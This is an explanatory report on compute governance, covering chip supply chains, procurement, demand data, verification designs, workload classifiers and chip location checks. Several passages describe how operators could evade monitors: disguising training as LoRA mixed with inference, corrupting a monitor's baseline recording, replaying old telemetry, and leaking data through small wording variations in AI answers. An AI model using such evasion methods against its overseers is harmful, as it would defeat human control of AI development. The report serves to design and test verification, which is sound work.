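# Compute Verification, Government Procurement and Compute Demand Data as Tools of AI Governance

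## What compute verification, public purchasing and demand data are meant to do

Compute means the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the chips that supply it. A government that wants to influence advanced AI can use compute verification to check where those chips are and what their operators do with them. Through public purchasing, or procurement, it can attach conditions to the AI products and computing services it buys. It can also collect demand data on how much compute firms buy, rent and use, preferably while demand is still changing.

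All three tools are new. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the general case for using compute to govern AI, and found that some of the ideas were being piloted while others still needed basic research. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty proposed hardware mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

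### Chips, clusters and workloads

An AI chip is a data-centre processor designed for AI work. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia, which first sold them for video games. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI models, perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another's results, so a GPU can do many of them at the same time on its thousands of small cores.

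For large jobs, operators join chips into a cluster that works as one system. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists a liquid-cooled unit of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and says that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can function as a single computer. Clusters of that size need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

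A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. US export officials measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. Analysts often use H100-equivalents instead, named after a common Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts other chips to this unit using their highest 8-bit speed and cautions that real performance depends on the task.

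A workload is the job a set of chips is doing, such as training or inference. In training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users' requests. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running one copy takes a few. A company with a billion users runs very many copies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's 2025 compute divided about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training. Inference therefore uses a huge amount of compute in total, but each copy is small, which creates a problem for regulators. By Barnett's count, the weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, come to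 about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

### One chip, from designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs the chip, and a fabricator, usually TSMC of Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A packager then joins the processor to its high-speed memory. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90% in 2020. Few firms work at this end of the chain, so the records are good. The designer has records of what it ordered, the fabricator of how many wafers it processed, and the packager of how many working units it produced. The fabricator and packager also have reason to keep files on who designed a chip, because US export rules presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled one (Morrison Foerster,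 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Next, a server maker mounts the chips on boards and the boards in racks, and from this point the chips are harder to trace. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble whole installations), so its sales records often list a middleman as the buyer. Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. This is Nvidia's own estimate, and it is based on where the end customers are based, which may not be where the chips are installed.

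A chip may pass from a distributor through several resellers. Each company has invoices for its own purchase and sale, but there may be no complete record of the chain. Sometimes the only public trace is on the buyer's side. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists a contract that a Chinese state institute awarded for four Nvidia A100 chips, a model under US export restriction since October 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. Such a notice is a lead, but it does not prove diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user not covered by a licence, because the chips could have entered China before the restriction.

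Records improve again at the data centre. The owner has an inventory of its chips and, if it rents them out as a cloud provider, billing data too. According to Ansari, providers already collect data on hardware configuration, chip type, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. They can also run know-your-customer checks to find out who their customers are and who owns them. But a firm that runs chips on its own premises generates no such billing data, and a provider cannot see what its customers rent from rivals. The cloud customer, last in the chain, is often the only party that knows fully what the workload is. Some of the most important developers are cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI.

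Because the good records are at the two ends of the supply chain, one check is a mass balance, which estimates how many chips are missing by comparing the number manufacturers are known to have made with the number somebody can account for. Barnett thinks that tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. A government that starts tracking late must therefore reconstruct the history of the chips sold before then.

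### Why chips attract regulators, and the main doubt

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Chips are also quantifiable, since one can count them and check their specifications, and their supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms do worse on most of these properties because once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. For example, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

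Ownership has become more concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator with access to these five companies could in principle see most of the world's AI compute. But the remaining 29% is still a large number of chips, and could be enough for a secret training run.

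Opponents of the approach mostly accept these properties but dispute the link between compute and capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives gains of about four or five times a year from two families of models, with ranges running from one or two up to ten. Barnett collects estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 3 times a year, a training job that needs 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,200 after four years. At 60 times, it would need about 1,700 after one year. A compute threshold set in law does not adjust for these gains unless someone changes it.

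Small models add to the doubt. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with distilled ones, which learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. On a set of problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, a distilled model with 8 billion weights scored 86%, about the same as a model with 235 billion weights (85.7%) that took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example to argue that chips were once a chokepoint but that treating them as a permanent one is out of date.

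The 60,000 figure is weaker than it looks because it cannot include the compute used to train the teacher model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimates for this reason. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore still hold back the small models distilled from them, at least until a capable teacher is available to everyone, when this argument becomes much weaker. Efficiency gains also help the firms with the most chips, and those firms do not behave as if compute mattered less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Chatham House still wants thresholds on training compute, alongside controls on inference and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud.

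The remaining doubts about compute controls concern how long they can work and which models they can cover. The controls can affect frontier AI development for some years, but their thresholds have to fall as methods improve. Barnett, who favours such controls, concedes that they would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and would restrict some AI research to delay that point. Sastry and colleagues concede that narrow models with dangerous capabilities may need little compute from the start.

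Compute verification also raises legal and privacy objections. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who the verifiers would be, how they would secure the data they collect, and whether exposing it to a government would violate privacy or trade secrets. They expect companies to resist monitoring built into chips, and cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI open a suspect's iPhone. Sastry and colleagues would address part of this objection by exempting small-scale compute. That would spare individuals and small firms, but someone could still run a stolen model on a few exempt GPUs.

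### Where, who, what and whether

People arguing about compute often treat four separate questions as one: where a chip is, who uses it, what it computes, and whether the resulting model may be deployed.

In practice, verification starts with a chip's location, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as often necessary to establish before checking anything else about the chip. Inspectors can visit, or they can use ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a signed reply from the chip to work out the farthest away it could be. Even when a chip is at its declared location, neither method shows who is using it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them in a neighbouring country.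 The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, moved to close this route in November 2026.

To learn what a chip computes, a verifier has to examine the workload. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Most proposals separate declared use, which the operator has reported, from undeclared use. For declared use, the chip might supply an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement of its identity or of the software it runs. The verifier might instead use re-execution, running a sample of the work again on trusted machines to see whether the results match. Undeclared use is harder to verify because there is no report to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses it indirectly. If nearly all chips are accounted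 for, and all of those are verifiably doing other work, little computing capacity is left for a secret project.

Officials cannot decide whether to allow a model's deployment from compute measurements alone. A verifier might establish that a training run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing whether the model would help someone design a pathogen. Answering that question requires tests of the model itself, such as those run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Someone must also have the authority to block deployment. As a customer, a government can refuse a model for its own agencies, but it can restrict what the supplier sells to others only if the supplier agrees to this in the contract.

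| Question | Compute verification | Public purchasing | Demand data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Yes, for chips the verifier knows about | Only for suppliers that must disclose it | Roughly, by owner or region |
| Who uses it? | In part, through customer checks | Only for suppliers that must disclose it | Estimates for the largest users |
| What does it compute? | Declared use in principle; undeclared use with difficulty | Only if the contract gives inspectors access | No, only how much capacity is in use |
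| May the model be deployed? | No | Yes, for the government's own use | No |

### How the tools depend on one another

Each tool supplies something the others lack. Demand data help inspectors choose where to look. For example, a region that buys far more chips than its known data centres can hold is worth inspecting. The data also need verification, because most of them are estimates or companies' own reports. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were in operation, but it reached the second figure by assuming that chips start work one quarter after they are sold. The difference of 4 million is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and only someone with access to the sites could tell how many of those chips were idle. Owners have little reason to volunteer that access, but a government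 can make reporting and inspection a condition of its purchase contracts. It can also add a flow-down clause, which the supplier must include in contracts with its own suppliers, so that the duty extends to the cloud company whose chips an AI developer rents.

The evidence on these tools is uneven. For verification, design studies can show that a scheme is coherent, technical tests can show that a component works under the conditions tested, and calculations can estimate how inspection effort grows under given assumptions about cheating and error. Enforcement records document actual smuggling, but only the cases that were detected. For purchasing, there is legal and economic analysis, and there are a few cases in which a government used its contracts to press an AI supplier. Demand data come from measurements, many made by private organisations using company filings.

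## Design studies of how to check what chips are used for

In most designs for checking what AI chips compute, the operator of a data centre declares its workloads, a device records evidence of what the chips did, and a verifier tests a random sample of the declarations against that evidence. This scheme goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to detect a forbidden training run without seeing the developer's data or models, and assumed that an operator would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply.

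### The declared-workload scheme

The operator begins by keeping a transcript of each training run, which contains the settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier receives only a hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The hashes therefore commit the operator to one account of the run without revealing it. They do not show that the account is true, because the operator could also hash a false transcript.

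The verifier also needs evidence that the operator cannot forge. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) provides this evidence. At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy. An operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The weights result from all the training up to that point, so each snapshot is a fingerprint of the run. If the firmware is genuine, the snapshot proves that the chip held those weights at that time. But Shavit found no straightforward way to tell training from the chips' non-AI jobs. The design therefore exempts some chips from logging, and a cheating operator would try to use those.

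The recording can also happen at the edge of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for every cable that connects the chips to the outside world. The gateway hashes the content of all traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier. It also overwrites the parts of each packet's header where an operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. The overwriting needs random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. An optical splitter, which passively divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can then confirm that only hashes leave the building, and neither side has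 to trust the other's processors.

The gateway does not record what happens inside the data centre, so an operator could still train a secret model there. The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting that model out. The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers, because an operator can hide data in small variations of wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) would escape detection. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

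Once the operator has committed to its records, the verifier picks some at random and asks for the data behind them. The same authors calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Sampling cannot reveal work that left no record.

The sampled data go to a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the data match the earlier hashes, reruns the declared computation, and reports only whether the checks passed. It can also test whether the declared model complies with the rules, for example by measuring its capabilities.

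Under Shavit's plan, inspectors also routinely examine a random sample of the operator's chips. They check serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. The verifier checks these hashes against the operator's transcripts. A mismatch suggests a false declaration, though faulty equipment or bad records could also be the cause. Refusing to cooperate would be a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit.

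Even a perfect set of matches would show only that the declared work is real. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier uses compute accounting, which means adding up the chip-hours of all verified workloads and checking that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this argument is hard to make with most methods. For example, an operator could report an honest job as slower than it was and use the time saved for something else, so the verifier has to estimate how fast the job could have run.

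### Re-execution

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so Shavit proposes to repeat short segments, using a method called proof of learning. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, that are k training steps apart. The trusted cluster starts from Wᵢ, trains on the declared data for k steps, and arrives at its own version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the distance between the two versions is small enough:

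‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise, which makes even two honest runs drift apart.

A pass proves that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to approximately the next one, but a different training history might lead there too. After the method was published, other researchers found ways to forge transcripts that passed. Shavit's version of the problem is harder because the cheating operator has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run.

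Some rules would make forgery harder. If the operator must start every run from weights produced by a known random procedure, it cannot present one long run as several short ones. If it must commit to its training data in advance, it cannot invent data later to fit a snapshot. The second rule may not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because that data does not exist when the run begins. Shavit left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

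The evidence is better for inference, where the obstacle is again noise. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of additions, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off. In the paper's method, the provider and the verifier share the seed that generates the random numbers for choosing each token, and the verifier compares the provider's choices with its own without requiring every token to match. More than 98% of the tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had secretly switched to a cheaper, compressed version of the model. In one model, small changes to settings were harder to detect when the honest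 comparison runs came from two different types of GPU.

These tests dealt with providers that cut corners or make mistakes, and a state hiding a weapons project would try harder to avoid detection. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else, are still too slow to replace the trusted cluster. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

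Developers could also make inference exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a method in which a server generates tokens at normal speed, replays them in a fixed arrangement, and releases only those that match. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has published code for repeatable inference in a large production model. If the operator also logs every relevant setting, a verifier with identical hardware could demand an exact match. This would stop most of the leakage through the AI's answers.

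### Six layers and a shared data centre

In July 2025 two groups tried to combine such parts into complete systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They considered only large-scale use (thousands of chips for several months). For declared use, they asked whether the models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, and whether they comply with the rules. For undeclared use, they asked whether the operator has accounted for all the work in known data centres, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

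Their answer is six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own:

- Security features inside AI chips would log what the chips do. They offer the clearest view, but the verifier has to trust the chip's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing.
- Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declaration. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, though the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip.
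- Analog sensors would measure physical signals such as power use. The verifier would combine the measurements with re-execution to check that the declared work explains the total.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Interviews with staff might bring out inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations by their own means, without needing the other state's cooperation.

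The layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both rely on re-execution in trusted clusters, so a flaw in re-execution would weaken both. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are, so a state that can intimidate its engineers weakens both. Still, the layers based on people are the only ones that governments could start using with little preparation.

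In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover too.

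Both of their schemes depend on a neutral, mutually verified data centre that the parties to a treaty would build, maintain and guard together. It would be a larger and more political version of Shavit's trusted cluster. The operator would bring its real data and the verifier its secret tests, and neither would see the other's. One scheme produces the hashes with confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that encrypts data so that outsiders cannot read it and lets the chip attest to the code it runs. The other produces them with new, narrow-purpose hardware in the network, much like the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues later specified.

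Harack and colleagues see advantages in narrow-purpose hardware. Nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished top-end chip without destroying it. A simple device for hashing traffic does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make it together in an older factory, or they could test it without taking it apart. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, though they say the cost and time of using this scheme at scale are unknown. States may find it harder to agree on the neutral data centre than to build it, because its location affects what each could do if the other left the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

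### Physical access or new hardware

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using on-site inspectors in place of much of the missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras without waiting for new hardware. They could also enforce limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data pass between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text of users' requests and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. This setup needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and the inspectors never see any code.

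Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would replace much of this access with new hardware. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone opens it. In Ansari's description, the processor monitors all instructions and data going in and out, and can count FLOP without counting any twice. It could also save snapshots of memory or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. One enclosed processor is easier to protect than features spread across a chip, but if an attacker defeats it, the whole guarantee fails. There is no published estimate of how much the design would slow the AI chip down.

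Estimates of preparation time vary because they refer to different versions of the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one FlexHEG version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years to develop new chips with such mechanisms built in, and another 4 years before enough of them are in use. On his feasibility scale, which runs from "currently deployable" to "speculative", cloud billing records get the top rating and counting FLOP on the chip "requires R&D". He also argues that governance hardware need not resist every attack, so long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find.

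| Scheme | Do existing chips suffice? | What access do inspectors need? | What secrets are exposed? | How long is the preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs and transcripts (Shavit) | Only those with the right security features | A random sample of chips | The transcript, inside the trusted cluster | Unknown; secure transcript checks are unsolved |
| Confidential computing (Harack and colleagues) | Yes, for some leading chips | Inspection, then constant monitoring | Data, if someone breaks the chip's security | A few years for the whole system |
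| Network gateway (Cankaya and colleagues) | Yes | Every outside cable and constant monitoring of the building | Sampled traffic, inside the trusted cluster | A few months for a demonstration device |
| Bandwidth limits | Yes, with minor changes to equipment | Regular access to the site | The number and layout of chips | Short, once inspectors have access |
| FlexHEG | Yes, for a version added later | Less, once the enclosures are in place | Whatever the guarantee processor reveals | Under two years for one version, before installation |

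The schemes that could start soonest need the most access. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or delay, four include checks on the chip, and three would re-run declared workloads. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorts ten methods partly by whether a state can use them alone or needs the suspected state's permission. If a government refuses inspectors, the methods that remain are mostly those that need no permission, and they reveal little about what a chip is computing.

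Koopmanschap and Barten point out one fallback that needs no new technology. If the verifier cannot determine what some chips are doing, the operator can switch them off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. This would be very expensive for the operator but easy to verify.

### Telling training from inference

Some proposed agreements would limit training but not inference, so a verifier would have to tell the two apart. A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes data and produces an output. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it lacks the physical traces that the other two phases leave.

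Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these traces in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and trained a classifier that identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier. On types of disguise that were new to it, the classifier was at least 90% accurate for 15 of the 20, but only about 43% accurate for the hardest, which mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

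The method also assumes that nobody falsifies the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the customer does not control the machine. But an operator that owns the machine can send the verifier old readings from an innocent workload, so the classifier would then need protected hardware.

An external sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. From five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. After learning from other disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of cases for three of the four. For the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, it detected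 48–88%, and adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%, which would delay a secret project but not necessarily stop it.

The probe could let a foreign inspector steal the model it monitors. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

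Both classifiers learn to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that records the declared work and flags anything that looks different, so the verifier does not have to anticipate how training might be disguised. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same frequency held across 100,000 GPUs, they would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

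The monitor's weak point is the inspectors' recording of honest work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It showed no sign of a fault and still flagged ordinary training in a control test. An operator that secretly trains while inspectors make the recording could therefore cause the monitor to miss such training from the start. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator that adapts its disguise to the detector, and the test model had only 168 million weights.

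Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear, because a model that learns from its own attempts spends much of the training run on inference. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded this kind of training. Bandwidth limits avoid the need to classify workloads, but a group of 128 chips can still train small models or adapt large ones. A verifier who needs to know about such uses would have to use re-execution.

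### Work spread over many sites

A developer that wants to hide a large training run can divide it among several data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that would be forbidden at a single site. Exempting small data centres would then create a loophole, so the verifier may have to monitor relatively small ones too. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings.

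Dividing the work among sites gives the operator less protection if every site is monitored, because the sites have to exchange model updates, and this traffic would pass through gateways that hash it. Separate firms could still each contribute a few chips, so that an audit of any one firm would find little. Shavit proposes treating all operators as one and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips. That requires far more inspections, and he thinks it is likely to be feasible only for the largest training runs.

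Cloud customers can divide work in the same way by renting from several providers and staying below each one's reporting threshold. To detect this, the providers would have to compare records, and each would have to recognise training on its own machines. A customer who disguises training well enough to evade one provider's classifier could therefore evade the shared system too.

Unmonitored sites are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. As dangerous training needs less and less compute, they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the monitoring of known chips does. Bandwidth limits would also block fewer large training runs than they do today if developers learn to train efficiently over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues assume they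 will across distant sites.

### Designs and determined states

The design studies found no step known to be impossible. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, and Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. These are expert judgements, but Baker and colleagues also say that many of the parts have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the layers based on chips and external devices can probably be evaded until research advances.

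A state also has ways to cheat that a company lacks. It could pressure a chipmaker to add a hidden way of disabling the logs. Shavit recognises this as an additional problem when the verifier cannot trust the firmware's author. Because the state controls the buildings, it might also send data out by radio, through the power lines or even as changes in heat. Cankaya and colleagues leave those channels to physical monitoring. Researchers cannot calculate whether guards and inspectors would find such a channel, and the best available test is to have skilled attackers try to build one.

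Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They call for a small hardware demonstration with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, and expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

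## Tests of whether a chip's identity, integrity and location can be checked

Most verification schemes assume that inspectors can tell whether a chip is the one its owner declared, whether anyone has altered it, and where it is. Researchers have tested parts of all three checks on real hardware, but mostly on a handful of chips and without anyone trying to cheat.

### How a chip proves its identity

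Attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer places in each chip. The manufacturer also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip combines the number with hashes of its firmware and settings, signs the result with the secret key and sends it back. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the secret key can produce it. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old reply. The verifier also compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

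Remote checks of a chip's identity and integrity already work on current AI chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype chat system in which a laptop obtains signed reports from a cloud server's CPU and Nvidia H100 GPU before it sends any data. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a CPU together with H100 or B200 GPUs. These systems protect a customer who rents someone else's machine. A government enforcing a treaty or an export rule has a harder problem, because the party being checked owns the chip and keeps it in its own building.

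The verifier has to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips and to keep the secret keys from leaking. It also has to trust the firmware to report its own state correctly, even if the owner has installed an old version with a known flaw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against such downgrades is probably not secure enough, and that new chips might be necessary. Most GPUs cannot run the whole procedure alone, so the CPU relays their signed messages, and the design has to stop the CPU from copying the GPU's key.

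An attestation also does not show where a chip is, since a genuine chip produces a valid signature anywhere. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) partly addresses this by combining the processor's attestation with a second chain of certificates from the cloud provider. A customer can then check that a program is running on that provider's machines rather than an impostor's, but the method is of little use to a regulator who suspects the provider itself.

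### Distance from a reply time

To learn where the chip is, a verifier can time the signed reply. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its question, the signal has travelled at most 200 × t km there and back, so the chip lies within a radius r of the server:

r = ½ × t × 200 km

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that radius. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the routers and the signing take time. The owner can add delay on purpose, but this only enlarges the circle, and the chip is still inside it. Timing replies to several trusted servers in known places, called landmarks, gives a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

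A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply reveals almost nothing about its location. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes finding an arbitrary chip anywhere in the world, which still involves several unsolved problems, from showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. The second task is easier because an honest owner wants to pass and needs only a landmark close enough to keep the circle of possible locations clear of the border. It becomes demanding near a border. If a data centre is 40 km from the border, even a landmark next door would need to receive the signed reply within 0.4 ms.

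The Global Positioning System (GPS) is precise to between 3 and 100 metres in most cases. Timing methods are far less precise, at 10 to 1,000 km according to IAPS, but that is enough for many questions about which country a chip is in. IAPS advises against relying on GPS alone because equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals. GPS signals also may not reach chips inside a data centre.

Designers usually give up some of the certainty of the physical limit to get circles small enough to be useful. In a later seven-step plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the landmarks first ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the real network. They then fit a curve that covers about 95% of these measurements and use it to estimate the chip's greatest likely distance. The resulting circle can be wrong, so the landmarks take the fastest of about 20 pings and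 flag a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days.

A cheat with an unusually fast private line could exploit the calibration, since its chip would seem closer than it is. Such a line cannot exceed the physical speed limit for fibre, but a radio link might, because radio travels through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A verifier worried about this would have to assume the higher speed, and a 10 ms reply would then show only that the chip is within 1,500 km. Someone who controlled a landmark could also falsify its measurements. The seven-step plan relies on a method that stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a central registry of where each chip should be.

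### What researchers have measured

Engineers have demonstrated timed, signed replies on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they used Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a government could rent much of the landmark network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and give neither the number of chips nor an error rate. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can run on an existing AI chip, but not how often honest owners would be wrongly accused. Nvidia is developing its own version, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

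In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs as ordinary customers, without using any manufacturer's key, and compared each machine's declared site with 11 false ones.

| Measurement by Alpay and Alpay | Landmarks that responded | Smallest circle | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pings from a rented machine declared to be in Sofia | 30 of 48 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
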